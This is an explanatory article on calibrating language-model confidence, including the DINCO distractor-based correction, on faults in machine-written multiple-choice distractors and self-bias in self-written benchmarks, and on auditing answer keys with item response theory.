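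| GPT-4o on SimpleQA | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Without options | 35.1% | 0.450 |
| With options | 73.4% | 0.037 |

GPT-4o is now an old model, but the reason its calibration improved with options still matters. Average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the expected calibration error, so GPT-4o's average confidence was at most 80% without options and between 70% and 77% with them. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level without options, its average confidence there was exactly 80%. In that case, adding options lowered its confidence by only 3 to 10 points and raised its accuracy by 38 points.

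Most of the improvement came from higher accuracy. If the model's average stated confidence had stayed at 80%, the rise in accuracy alone would have cut the gap between confidence and accuracy from 45 points to about 7.

Lucky guesses can explain much, but not all, of the extra accuracy. A model that knew 35.1% of the answers and narrowed every other question to two options would score 67.6%. GPT-4o scored higher, so on some of those other questions it must have recognised the answer or ruled out every distractor.

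The prompt also stated that the right answer was among the options. This rules out some rival answers, so a consistent model that kept the same answer would become more confident. Instead, GPT-4o's average confidence seems to have fallen slightly. Seeing plausible alternatives may have made it more cautious, or it may have been correcting a first estimate that was too high. The averages can't distinguish these explanations because the model could also change its answer.

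On TriviaQA, which is easier for strong models, GPT-4o's calibration error rose from 0.071 to 0.083 when the prompt included answer options. This fits the same explanation, because a model that already answers most questions correctly has little accuracy to gain. *Mind the Confidence Gap* also reports relative accuracy gains of up to 460%, but large relative gains are easiest when accuracy starts low. A model that improved from 5% to 28% would have gained 460% and still be close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

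The choice of questions may have exaggerated the overconfidence. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that a model can be well calibrated on a whole set of questions and badly calibrated on part of it. For example, a model might be 80% sure of each of 100 answers and get 80 of them right. If a tester looking for hard questions keeps all 20 errors and only 11 of the right answers, the model's accuracy on those 31 questions is 35%, but its confidence is still 80%. Selection this severe would give a perfectly calibrated model as much calibration error as GPT-4o has on SimpleQA. Nobody has measured how much of GPT-4o's calibration error is due to selection.

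None of this makes GPT-4o's confidence more reliable when someone asks it a question without supplying the answer. The calibration error in that case is still 0.450.

### Letting a model compare its own answers

A tester can also show a model alternatives that it wrote itself, which avoids giving away the right answer. Kadavath and colleagues did this in 2022. They asked a model a question, then showed it one of its own answers and asked whether that answer was true or false. They used the probability the model gave to "true" as its confidence.

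Without worked examples, these probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. The researchers suggest that a model's own wrong answers are harder for it to judge than wrong options from elsewhere because they already seem plausible to it. They therefore showed the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them. In one example, the question is who was the third president of the United States. The model sees its answers, which are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington, and must judge whether Monroe is correct.

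The extra answers clearly improved the judgements on short-answer questions, but helped less with computer programs and worked mathematics. The list shows the model rival answers, and also shows which answer it tends to repeat, such as Jefferson, which appears twice here. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

A model that sees several candidate answers together can use simple arithmetic to make its confidence figures add up to 100%, whatever its actual confidence in each one. It can't do this when asked about each candidate in a separate prompt, and its figures then often contradict one another. Matta and colleagues collected 16 answers from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to each of 1,500 SimpleQA questions. They grouped the answers with the same meaning, averaged the model's confidence within each group and added up the averages. Since only one answer can be correct, the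 total should be 1. It missed by 5.1 on average when the model stated its confidence, and by 4.1 when confidence was measured by the probability the model assigned to "true". A total can't fall more than 1 below its target, so the model was typically giving several incompatible answers close to full confidence.

Newer systems still have the problem. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested Jev, a model that supplies probabilities with its decisions, on sets of three labels of which exactly one applies. When Jev judged each label separately, the sum of the three probabilities exceeded 1 by 0.14. Jev also gave different probabilities when the same question was put in yes-or-no form and as a choice between options. It was still more consistent than Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary open model. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. Jev's were off by 0.064, compared with 0.122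 for Qwen's stated confidence and 0.293 for its first-token probabilities.

An ordinary calibration test can't detect such contradictions because it scores only one answer per question. A model might assign 60% confidence to 1980 as a person's birth year, and be right about 60% of the time when it assigns that confidence. It would pass the test even if it also assigned 60% confidence to 1990 when asked about that year.

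### Dividing by the rivals

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, use these contradictions to correct a model's confidence. They attribute the contradictions to suggestibility, meaning that a model that knows little about a subject is more likely to accept a claim simply because it appears in the prompt. For example, a model that has never learned when the Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan was born may be 60% sure of 1980 when asked about 1980, and 60% sure of 1990 when asked about 1990.

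Suppose a model, asked about each year separately, assigns a 60% probability to a man having been born in 1980, 60% to 1990 and 30% to 1985. These add up to 150%, although he can have been born in only one year. Dividing each by the total gives 40% for 1980, 40% for 1990 and 20% for 1985.

In the method, which Wang and Stengel-Eskin named DINCO, the model first answers the question normally and then produces rival answers. Where the software allows it, the researchers generate these with beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and so yields different answers instead of repeating the same one. For models that give no access to probabilities, they ask for a list of candidates. The model then rates how likely each candidate is to be correct, using a fresh prompt for each one.

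Some candidates should not count in full. If the model writes both "1990" and "the year 1990", adding the two ratings would count one rival twice. If its answer is "1980" and a candidate is "around 1980", the candidate isn't a rival at all. A small separate language model, trained to judge whether one statement implies or contradicts another, supplies two weights to deal with this. The corrected confidence in the original answer c₀ is

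f(c₀)/β, with β = max(1, f(c₀) + Σ f(c) × u(c) × d(c)).

Here f is the rating the model gives an answer on its own, and the sum runs over the rivals c. The weight u(c) is about one half if two candidates mean the same thing, and about a third if three do. The weight d(c) is close to 1 if the candidate contradicts the original answer and close to 0 if it doesn't. The floor of 1 prevents the method from raising confidence. If a model gives its answer 0.5 and the rivals 0.2 in total, the answer stays at 0.5, because the remaining 0.3 may belong to answers the model hasn't listed.

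One of the paper's examples asks what Carla keeps in her cello case in the film *The Living Daylights*. Qwen3-8B, an open model, answered "A gun" and rated that answer at 1.00. These are its ratings of the rivals:

| Candidate | Rating alone | Combined weight | Amount counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gun (the model's answer) | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| A bomb | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A stash of drugs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
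| A set of keys | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| A jar of spiders | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| A jar of pickled gherkins | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| A jar of pickles | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A jar of honey | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| A secret weapon | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A pair of binoculars | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The two answers about jars of pickles count roughly as one rival answer, and "a secret weapon" hardly counts because a gun is one. The total is 5.91, so the confidence in "A gun" falls from 1.00 to 0.17. The drop shows that the first rating meant little, since the model was just as confident in a bomb. But the official answer is "A machine gun", so "A gun" was nearly right even though the model's confidence in it fell sharply.

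DINCO's last step averages the corrected rating with the share of repeated answers that agree with the original one. These two measures carry different information, since Qwen3-8B gave its highest rating to the answer it was most likely to write on only 592 of 1,000 TriviaQA questions.

### Does the correction work?

If suggestibility causes overconfidence, a model's ratings of candidate answers should add up to more when it doesn't know the correct one. Wang and Stengel-Eskin checked this by having Qwen3-8B rate ten candidates for each of the 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The mean and median totals were both higher for the questions it answered wrongly. They found the same pattern for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA and for claims in biographies.

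The totals for right and wrong answers still overlapped. Some wrong answers had totals near zero, meaning the model rejected its own answer along with the competing ones. Many right answers had totals above 1, and the researchers suggest some of these were educated guesses. A high total is therefore stronger evidence that the model doesn't know the answer than that its answer is wrong.

They then compared expected calibration errors. In this table, the first five models answered TriviaQA questions and the last two SimpleQA:

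| Model | Answer rated alone | Repeated answers | Rating divided by total | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387 | 0.233 | 0.084 | 0.177 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.189 | 0.065 | 0.168 | 0.044 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.300 | 0.303 | 0.218 | 0.121 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240 | 0.236 | 0.171 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.153 | 0.129 | 0.194 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.089 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 | 0.170 | 0.105 | 0.088 |

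DINCO lowered the average error across the seven from 0.32 to 0.10. Unlike Chhikara's options, the competing answers came from the models themselves, so the improvement can't come from showing the models the right answer and raising their accuracy.

Division does not always reduce the error. In the table, it raised Qwen3-32B's error from 0.153 to 0.194, and only combining it with repeated answers lowered the error, to 0.065. An average of two measures can be better calibrated than either if one is too high and the other too low. For example, if a model's accuracy is 70% and the two measures average 83% and 51%, their mean is 67%, which is close to the accuracy. Something like this may explain the low figure for Qwen3-32B. For Qwen3-1.7B, division alone had a lower error than DINCO, which averages the two measures.

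A better test of whether the corrected ratings carry new information is how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured the chance that a right answer receives more confidence than a wrong one, which is 0.5 for a useless measure. This chance rose from 0.817 with the plain rating to 0.879 with DINCO for Qwen3-8B, and from 0.644 to 0.786 for GPT-4.1. Opposite errors that cancel on average would not by themselves produce these gains. However, for GPT-4.1, a much simpler measure, the probability that the model gave to the text of its answer, scored slightly higher than DINCO, at 0.800, although it was badly calibrated, with an error of 0.263.

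The version of DINCO for models that don't reveal probabilities was weaker. For GPT-4.1, its calibration error was 0.161, lower than that of repeated answers, but it scored only 0.605 at separating right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.750 for repeated answers. Someone deciding which answers to check would do better to ask the question several times.

Listing rival answers was less effective than rating each one alone. When models gave their ten best guesses and a probability for each in one reply, calibration error was lower than for the plain rating in three of the seven cases and higher in the other four.

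### Why a hundred repetitions don't help

Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tested whether using more repeated answers alone could match DINCO. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B was better calibrated with DINCO, using five rivals and five repeated answers, than with 100 repeated answers. They count DINCO as ten calls to the model, but it used 32% more computation than ten repeated answers because each rival also needs a rating. The 100 repeated answers used 7.6 times as much computation as DINCO.

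Repeating a question only gives a more precise estimate of how often the model gives an answer. If the model writes "1980" 95% of the time but is right on only 60% of such questions, a hundred repetitions will estimate the 95% better than ten, but won't bring the estimate closer to 60%. Asking whether the answer is 1990 can show that the model would accept another year just as readily, which no number of repetitions would reveal.

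The share of repeated answers also produces contradictions. Matta and colleagues took questions that need two facts, then supplied the first fact and asked only for the second. The second question can't be harder than the original, but on 31% of the pairs, the model's answers agreed with each other less often on the second question. With only 16 answers per question, chance must explain some of these cases. Even so, the second half of DINCO isn't a firm standard for correcting the first.

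### What the division assumes

Dividing by the total recovers a model's underlying beliefs only if suggestion inflates every answer by the same factor, which it may not. Suppose the model's underlying beliefs are 0.5 for 1980, 0.3 for 1990 and 0.2 for 1985, but suggestion inflates 1990 the most because it is a round number. If the factors are 1.2, 2 and 1.5 respectively, the ratings are again 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. Dividing by their total gives 0.4 for 1980 instead of the correct 0.5, and the error can't be detected from the ratings alone.

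Ratings also can't go above 1. If the underlying beliefs are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and suggestion multiplies each by four, the ratings are 1, 1 and 0.4. Dividing each rating by their sum then gives the leading answer 0.42 instead of 0.6. This problem is probably common, since Qwen3-8B rated a gun, a bomb, a stash of drugs and a jar of gherkins at 1.00 each.

Totals above 1 can also arise when a judge pulls every estimate towards the same starting point, according to research that Wang and Stengel-Eskin mention. Suppose a model's beliefs are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and it moves each a fifth of the way towards 0.5. Its ratings are then 0.82, 0.14 and 0.14, which add up to 1.10. The rating of 0.82 is already below the model's belief of 0.90, and dividing by 1.10 lowers it further, to 0.75. A correction in the wrong direction like this could explain the result for Qwen3-32B, but so could other causes.

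The second assumption is that the list contains the serious rivals. In the birth-year example, suppose the model would also have rated 1975 at 0.6 but never listed it. The total should have been 2.1, and the confidence in 1980 should have been 0.29 instead of 0.4. Beam search finds the answers the model is likely to write, which are often not the ones it would rate highest. A rival can also be the correct answer. When asked how long a Tunisian mufti had served, GPT-4.1 answered "17 years" and rated that answer at 0.85. It rated the correct answer, "three years", at 0.90, which helped reduce its confidence in "17 years" to 0.14.

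When a model rates nearly every option highly, its confidence after division depends on how many options are listed. In the version without probabilities, GPT-4.1 answered the same question with "2" and rated it 1.00, and it gave either 0.80 or 1.00 to every other whole number from 1 to 10. Division lowered its confidence to 0.10, but with only four alternatives, each rated 1.00, it would have been 0.20. The model could not tell the candidates apart, so neither number measures a belief. The weights matter for the same reason. Without them, the error of the divided rating for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.171 to 0.358.

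### Firm false beliefs

A model may be consistent about a false belief. For example, a model that learned about Jupiter's moons from old web pages might answer that Jupiter has the most moons of any planet, and rate Jupiter at 0.95, Saturn at 0.04 and Uranus at 0.01. These ratings add up to 1, so dividing by the total leaves them unchanged. If the model also gives the same answer every time, the second measure is 1.00, and DINCO's average of the two measures raises the model's confidence in the wrong answer to 0.975.

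If most errors came from confident misconceptions, Wang and Stengel-Eskin would expect right and wrong answers to have similar totals. Wrong answers have higher totals, which suggests that ignorance causes many of the errors but doesn't rule out misconceptions on individual questions. DINCO can lower a model's confidence when the model can't choose between rival answers, but not when it has chosen a wrong answer and rejects the alternatives.

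A later method, *CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026), puts more pressure on the model but has the same weakness. It adds a wrong suggestion to the prompt, such as a statement that Wikipedia gives a different answer, and records whether the model changes its answer and how far its confidence moves. When the suggestion sways the model easily, the method lowers its confidence more. The tasks have a fixed set of labels, so the alternatives are the labels the model did not choose, and no plausible alternative is missing. Across seven sets of classification tasks and six models, the average calibration error fell from 23% to 7%.

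Some of that fall may occur because the method uses examples with known answers to decide how much to reduce confidence on each task. Such examples can correct general overconfidence even if the suggestions provide no information. Accuracy also fell sharply as models became easier to sway, which is better evidence that the suggestions matter. When a model almost never changed its answer, its accuracy was often above 80% or 90%. Neither rival answers nor suggestions can expose the remaining errors, because the model changes those answers as rarely as it changes correct ones.

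## What goes wrong when a model writes the wrong options?

DINCO asks a model for rival answers to check the model's confidence. Benchmark developers also ask models for wrong answers, because people write distractors slowly and at some expense. The prompt usually contains the stem and the key. For the question about the capital of Burkina Faso, whose key is Ouagadougou, a model could spoil the item in several ways:

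| Fault | What the model writes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Also correct | "Ouaga", the city's everyday short name | An examinee who knows the answer can lose the point |
| Too weak | "Tokyo" | An examinee who knows nothing can rule it out |
| Alike in style | "The city of Bamako", "The city of Niamey", "The city of Accra" | The key stands out as the only bare name |
| Drawn from the writer's own confusion | "Bobo-Dioulasso", which the writer half believes | The writer's own score can be too low or too high |

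### Correct answers among the distractors

Balepur and colleagues compared MMLU with MMLU-Pro, which adds options written by a language model. Using the AI judges in their BenchMarker toolkit, they found implausible distractors in 7% of MMLU items and 17% of MMLU-Pro items, and more than one correct answer in 10% and 22%. One MMLU-Pro item asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", and one of the distractors is "does not change". A model that works out the answer still has to choose between two ways of writing it. If it picked the keyed option half the time on items with more than one correct answer, it would lose 11 points on MMLU-Pro and 5 on MMLU.

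An MMLU-Pro item can have nine distractors instead of three, so it has more chances to contain a bad one. The higher rates therefore don't mean that the model wrote worse options than people had. If every distractor had the same independent chance of a fault as in MMLU, the share of items with an extra correct answer would rise from 10% to 27% (1 − 0.9³), and the share with an implausible distractor from 7% to 20%. The actual figures are slightly lower, perhaps because experts reviewed the new options. But a single extra correct answer still makes an item faulty, however good its other options are.

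Negative stems make this fault more likely, as they seem to have done in *Turkish MMLU Pro*. When the task is to pick the incorrect statement, the distractors have to be true, but Lee, Kim and Jo (2025), in *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction*, found that their model strongly tended to write false ones. They therefore trained their model to decide whether the stem requires true or false statements before writing any.

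Common-sense questions are also hard to write wrong options for, because they often have several defensible answers. When Byun and Choi collected ratings of their model's distractors, all the low scores on common-sense reasoning came from options that were not clearly wrong.

### How models write distractors

A model that can't answer a question can't reliably tell which answers are wrong. In *Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?*, Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 to write three distractors for each of 429 school mathematics questions, without giving them the right answer. When DeepSeek had to respond immediately, the right answer appeared among its distractors 0.39 times per question on average. When it reasoned first, this average fell to 0.02, and the share of the experts' original distractors that it reproduced rose from 34% to 52%.

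The researchers then labelled the steps in 240 pieces of the models' reasoning. In 92.5% of the pieces from DeepSeek, the model worked out a full solution before proposing any distractor. It then usually introduced an error at one step. The right answer to 1/3 ÷ 1/2 is 2/3, for instance, but a pupil who forgets to invert the second fraction gets 1/6. Guides for item writers recommend this method because each wrong answer points to a specific mistake. The models rarely used the easier method of changing only how the right answer is written, such as by changing its sign.

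DeepSeek was good at imitating a described error, and 92% of its answers fit the description. It had more trouble finding the right answer and choosing among its candidates. Supplying the right answer raised its match with the experts from 52% to 56%. On 30 questions where the match was poor, it had generated about one usable distractor per question and then discarded it. Some mismatches aren't failures, however, because one misconception can lead to several wrong answers. Even with the experts' description of the error, DeepSeek's answer matched theirs only 62% of the time.

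Weak distractors can survive this selection because models are only moderately good at judging what will tempt people. Lee and colleagues showed models two distractors from a computer science question and asked which one more students had chosen. GPT-4o was right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on students' choices reached 67.5%.

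### Distractors that resemble each other

Replacing one model with another may not change the distractors much. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) had five models write distractors for about 2,000 factual questions in biopsychology, immunopharmacology and school science. The models wrote similar distractors, which were generally unlike the ones people had written. The overlap was greatest among the three models from the Qwen family.

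This seems to conflict with the finding that DeepSeek reproduced half of the experts' distractors, but the tasks differ. A common arithmetic error often leads to one particular number, while a factual question has many possible wrong names. Zotos and colleagues also counted only identical options as matches, whereas Zengaffinen and colleagues accepted different ways of writing the same answer.

If a person wrote the right answer and a model wrote the wrong options, the right answer may stand out. *SUREON* (2026), a benchmark about surgery videos, reports this problem in its first version. The right answers differed from the wrong options in length, detail and phrasing, and wrong options from a single model shared habits of grammar and vocabulary. Both cues let models guess correctly without the video. MMLU-Pro may have the same weakness.

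Machine-written options can also differ from the key in how well known they are. Zotos and colleagues retrieved the five Wikipedia passages closest in meaning to each set of options, then assigned each passage to the option it most resembled. On the science questions, where guessing would score 25%, always choosing the option with the most passages gave these results:

| Who wrote the distractors | Accuracy of the most prominent option |
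|---|---|
| People | 34.0% |
| Qwen3, three sizes | 38.0% to 39.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.4% |

Qwen's wrong answers tended to be more obscure than the correct one, which made the correct answer easier to guess than it was among wrong answers written by people. The other two models' wrong answers tended to be more prominent than the correct one, which helps a guesser much less. Someone who avoided the most prominent option in GPT-OSS's version and picked at random among the other three would score only 27%. The pattern was weaker on some of the other subjects.

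### Distractors from the writer's own confusions

A model that writes the distractors for a test can score too low compared with other models, because the distractors may include its own mistakes. If the model that wrongly favoured Banfora over Koudougou as the third-largest city in Burkina Faso writes distractors by listing its most likely answers other than the key, it will list Banfora. It will then choose Banfora when it takes the test, while a model that has never confused the two cities may get the item right.

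Conversely, a model's own distractors can be too easy for it. A model that solves a problem and then introduces an error, as DeepSeek did, has already worked out that its distractors are wrong. It will probably reject them again when tested, even if other models choose them. The model may also be able to reject its three distractors on an item whose answer it could not have produced, and so find the key by elimination.

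When a model writes the wrong options for questions it can't answer, it would score 0% on them if those options always included the wrong answer it favours, and 100% if it could always recognise them as wrong. A different model guessing among the same four options would score 25%.

### Does a model score higher on a test it wrote?

Most research on this question studies whole tests, where the model also writes the questions and often the answer key. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) divided a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models, both on a test the model had written and on a human-written test. They called the difference between the two ratios self-bias. Across seven models, self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models averaged 60%, a self-bias of 0.103 would equal about 6 percentage points.

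To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time. When a model reworded human-written questions, its relative score in mathematics rose by 0.02. When it wrote the questions but another model supplied the answer key, its score also rose by about 0.02. When it supplied the key to human-written questions, its score rose by 0.09. The main problem was therefore wrong keys, because a model that makes a mistake in the key tends to repeat it when it takes the test.

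Suppose two models each answer 88% of a set of four-option items correctly, and their errors are independent. If the first model writes the answer key and later gives the same answers, it scores 100%. The second scores only about 78%, almost all from items that both models answered correctly. The models are equally accurate, so the 22-point gap comes entirely from using the first model's answers as the key.

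Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found self-bias in a task with no answer options. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, and all three translated every text into English. Each model ranked itself first on average when it judged the translations of its own texts. The bias was smaller when a separate program did the scoring. Claude's advantage on its own texts fell from 0.55 of a place in the ranking to 0.09, and GPT-4.1's fell from 0.29 to 0.24.

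Xu and colleagues think a model with a limited command of a language falls back on stock patterns, which it translates more easily than other models do. The bias shrank when they chose more varied texts and was much weaker when the models wrote in English. A distinctive style might also help a model answer questions whose distractors it wrote, but a translation experiment can't establish that.

Hasegawa, Imrattanatrai and colleagues (2024), in *ProMQA*, found no such advantage. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote questions about cooking videos, and both then answered both sets in their own words. People checked the questions and graded the answers. The scores, out of 100, were:

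| Examinee | GPT-4o's questions | Gemini's questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 36.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.0 | 12.7 |

GPT-4o was the stronger model on this task. It beat Gemini by 8.8 points on its own questions and by 23.7 points on Gemini's, so self-bias doesn't explain its lead. Testing each model that wrote questions on every set can separate self-bias from ability and from the difficulty of each set.

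These results are compatible with Yuan and colleagues' findings because wrong answer keys caused most of the self-bias in that study, and the human check here would have removed many such keys. The models also wrote their questions from text descriptions but had to answer them from the video, so familiarity with their own wording may have helped them less.

### Ability and difficulty can look like self-bias

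Other comparisons show how easily self-bias can be confused with general strength. In *MultivationBench* (2026), models from the families that had helped to build the benchmark scored 5.9 points higher than the rest. Their lead was no larger on the tasks that models had written, so the researchers attribute it to general strength. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) reports that four families had almost no advantage on tests written by their own family. However, it compares each family with the others on one writer's test, so a weak family whose self-bias raised its score to the others' level would appear unbiased.

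In *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), at least six models wrote tests in each subject and at least ten took them. Most model families did slightly better on their own items than on other families', but Claude and Qwen3 did worse on their own. This measure depends on item difficulty, since a family that writes unusually hard items will appear to be at a disadvantage on them.

*PolicyLLM* (2026) had three models write questions and seven answer them. It reports that, compared with their scores on a mixed set, GPT-4o gained 7 points on its own questions, Qwen-3 gained 3 and Claude 4 Sonnet lost 15. But Llama-4 gained 6 points on GPT-4o's questions, and every model gained on Qwen-3's, Qwen-3 least of all. The figures also look unreliable. Claude scored 69% on its own questions and 49% on GPT-4o's, but 85% on a set the two supplied together. If that set combined the same questions,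 Claude's score on it would have to lie between 49% and 69%.

### Changing only the wrong options

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the distractors. To do so, a tester could keep the stems and the human-written keys fixed, have several models write distractors from the same prompt, and give every version of the test to each of those models. If GPT-4o usually led Gemini by 10 points but led by 15 with its own distractors and by 5 with Gemini's, each model would have an advantage on the distractors it wrote.

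*Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this with questions about videos of young children and their carers. It puts distractors written by humans and others written by a Qwen model in the same question, so both kinds share a stem and a key. Models from the Qwen family were no more likely to avoid Qwen's distractors. Only one model wrote distractors, so the result may not apply to other models. Opposite effects could also have cancelled out in the average, if the models recognised some of Qwen's distractors as wrong but shared the confusion behind others.

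### Safeguards

One precaution is to have several models write the items. When Yuan and colleagues combined tests from different models, self-bias in mathematics fell from 0.10 to 0.02, and the correlation with scores on the human-written test rose from 0.84 to 0.92. Most of the drop in self-bias occurred because each model wrote a smaller share of the items. With three models, each wrote about a third of the items, and self-bias was 0.031, about a third of its earlier value. With seven models, it was 0.008.

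There is less evidence for mixing options from different models within one item. *Proof2Hybrid* (2025) describes a mathematics benchmark for which five models each wrote six flawed versions of a statement or proof. The researchers randomly kept two from each model and removed exact duplicates. This should prevent one model's style from dominating. But Zotos and colleagues' results suggest that different models may write much the same wrong answers, so mixing them may add little variety.

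Another safeguard is a separate checker. Yuan and colleagues let each model that wrote questions revise its answer key after seeing other models' answers and reasoning. The share of correct keys in mathematics rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%. In language understanding, the revision lowered self-bias from 0.080 to 0.058. Human checkers may be stricter, as Hasegawa and colleagues' reviewers rejected about a fifth of 500 machine-written questions.

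Limiting what the writer can invent also helps. In *SOMA* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash both wrote and took the video test, but it only filled in fixed question templates. Set rules produced the correct answers and distractors from existing annotations of the videos. The researchers also removed questions that Gemini and at least one of three other models could answer without the video. This helps remove questions that give away their answers, but selecting questions that the writer got wrong can make its score misleadingly low, as happened to Claude Haiku on the Ukrainian judges' examination.

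Asking a model to repair faulty items is less reliable. Balepur and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and a large Qwen model TruthfulQA items to repair, along with a list of the items' writing errors. The share of items with at least two errors fell from 97% to 64–68%, but 56–68% of the rewritten items had a new error. A tester therefore has to check each item again after a repair.

The simplest protection is to leave the model that wrote the options out of the ranking. In Xu and colleagues' study, three models each wrote a test, and each test favoured the model that wrote it. But when the researchers tested three open models on Bemba, all three writers' tests ranked Gemma first, Mistral second and Qwen third. Leaving out models closely related to the writer is safer still, since the Qwen models' overlapping distractors suggest that they may share confusions.

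A good test does not seem to require the strongest model as its writer, so testers can leave the writer out of the ranking and still include the strongest model, which is often the one they most want to rank. Zheng and colleagues found only a moderate correlation, 0.37, between how well models answered questions and how well they wrote them. GPT-5 mini, a small model, wrote the items that separated examinees best, and the researchers had to discard only 3.5% of its items, compared with 14.1% of Qwen3's.

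## How can the quality of questions and options be checked?

Balepur and colleagues surveyed 39 papers that introduced multiple-choice benchmarks between 2013 and 2025, and found that 23% reported no quality control. Several of these papers took their questions from human examinations and assumed they were sound.

In a full audit, the tester records which option each model chose on each item, computes statistics for each option, flags suspicious items, sends them to experts, repairs the faulty ones and retests them.

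### One item from start to finish

Suppose that an item asks in which year Upper Volta took the name Burkina Faso, and that its author marked 1983 as the key. Forty models answer it. The tester ranks them by their scores on the other items and splits them into halves of 20. The numbers are invented:

| Option | Weaker 20 | Stronger 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 5 | 2 |
| 1983 (marked key) | 10 | 1 |
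| 1984 | 5 | 17 |
| 2020 | 0 | 0 |

The saved choices show that 17 of the 20 stronger models chose 1984, and that no model chose 2020. If the tester had saved only whether each answer was right, the record would show 11 right answers out of 40, and the item would look like a hard one on which most models guess.

Ordinary distractor analysis flags both problems. Agreement with the marked key falls from 50% in the weaker half to 5% in the stronger half, and the option 2020 fails the 5% rule. An expert then looks up the date and finds that the key is wrong, because Thomas Sankara took power in 1983 but renamed the country in 1984. The question's author probably confused the two events.

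The expert should decide from a source, not from the models' answers. If the tester changed every flagged key to the answer that the strongest models prefer, those models' scores would rise whether or not they were right. It also helps if the expert doesn't know which items raised suspicion, because someone who expects a fault is more likely to find one, so the tester can mix in items that look sound. The audit of *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, covered the 20 questions that the fewest models answered correctly and 20 that all 21 models answered correctly. However, the reviewers belonged to the consortium that wrote the questions and may have known who wrote each one.

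To repair the item, the tester marks 1984 as the key and replaces 2020 with 1987, the year of Sankara's death. Applying the new key to the saved answers raises accuracy from 28% to 55% without running any model again. The tester still has to rerun the models to check the new distractor, because a model that chose 1984 before may now prefer 1987. If three of the weaker models and none of the stronger ones choose 1987, it works as a distractor. If several of the stronger ones choose it, the tester sends the item back to the expert.

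In a benchmark with thousands of items, the main difficulty is choosing which ones to send to experts. Many statistics can help with this, and *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) sorts them into four groups. Some compare an item with other single items, some compare it with the rest of the test, some measure the effect of removing it, and some use the parameters of a fitted curve. Each group is sensitive to a different kind of fault, so an item can pass one check and fail another.

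### Fitting each item twice

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, search for items on which stronger models agree with the answer key less often than weaker ones. They use the four-parameter curve, which has a ceiling that represents the success rate of the strongest models. This ceiling is normally close to 1 but may be close to 0 if the key is wrong.

They first estimate each model's ability, using only items on which success goes together with success on similar items, so that wrong keys don't distort the scale. They then hold the abilities fixed and fit every item twice, once with the ceiling forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0. In the first fit, the curve can rise with ability or stay level, but it can't fall. In the second, it can fall or stay level, but it can't rise. The method compares the two fits by

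Δℓ = ℓ(ceiling 0) − ℓ(ceiling 1),

where ℓ is the average log-likelihood per model, which is higher when a curve predicts the answers better. A positive Δℓ means that the falling curve fits better, and the item gets a flag.

A simplified calculation for the invented item uses one probability for each half of the models instead of a smooth curve. If the probability of choosing 1983 can't fall with ability, the best fit is 11/40, or 0.275, in both halves, and ℓ is −0.59. If it can fall, the best fit is 0.50 in the weaker half and 0.05 in the stronger half, and ℓ is −0.45. Δℓ is therefore 0.14. With 1984 as the key, agreement rises from 0.25 to 0.85, and Δℓ is −0.20.

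A tester could instead fit the curve once and look for low ceilings, but this is less reliable. For one item with a wrong key, the ordinary fit gave a ceiling of 0.73 even though agreement with the key clearly fell as ability rose.

Land and Bikel applied the method to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, and it flagged 874 items. Among the 200 with the highest Δℓ, excluding those with no single best answer, 95% had a wrong answer key.

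The 95% figure measures agreement with another strong model, GPT-5.4. The researchers used it to decide which keys were wrong because checking some 20,000 items by hand was impractical. GPT-5.4 read arguments from up to three strong models for the key and up to three for the main alternative, then gave a verdict. Leaving it out of the 114 models hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items, but this doesn't rule out errors from false beliefs that it shares with the others. The researchers also read the most suspicious items themselves, except those from GPQA-Diamond, and found that GPT-5.4 had identified many real faults but sometimes accepted a key when neither answer was clearly better.

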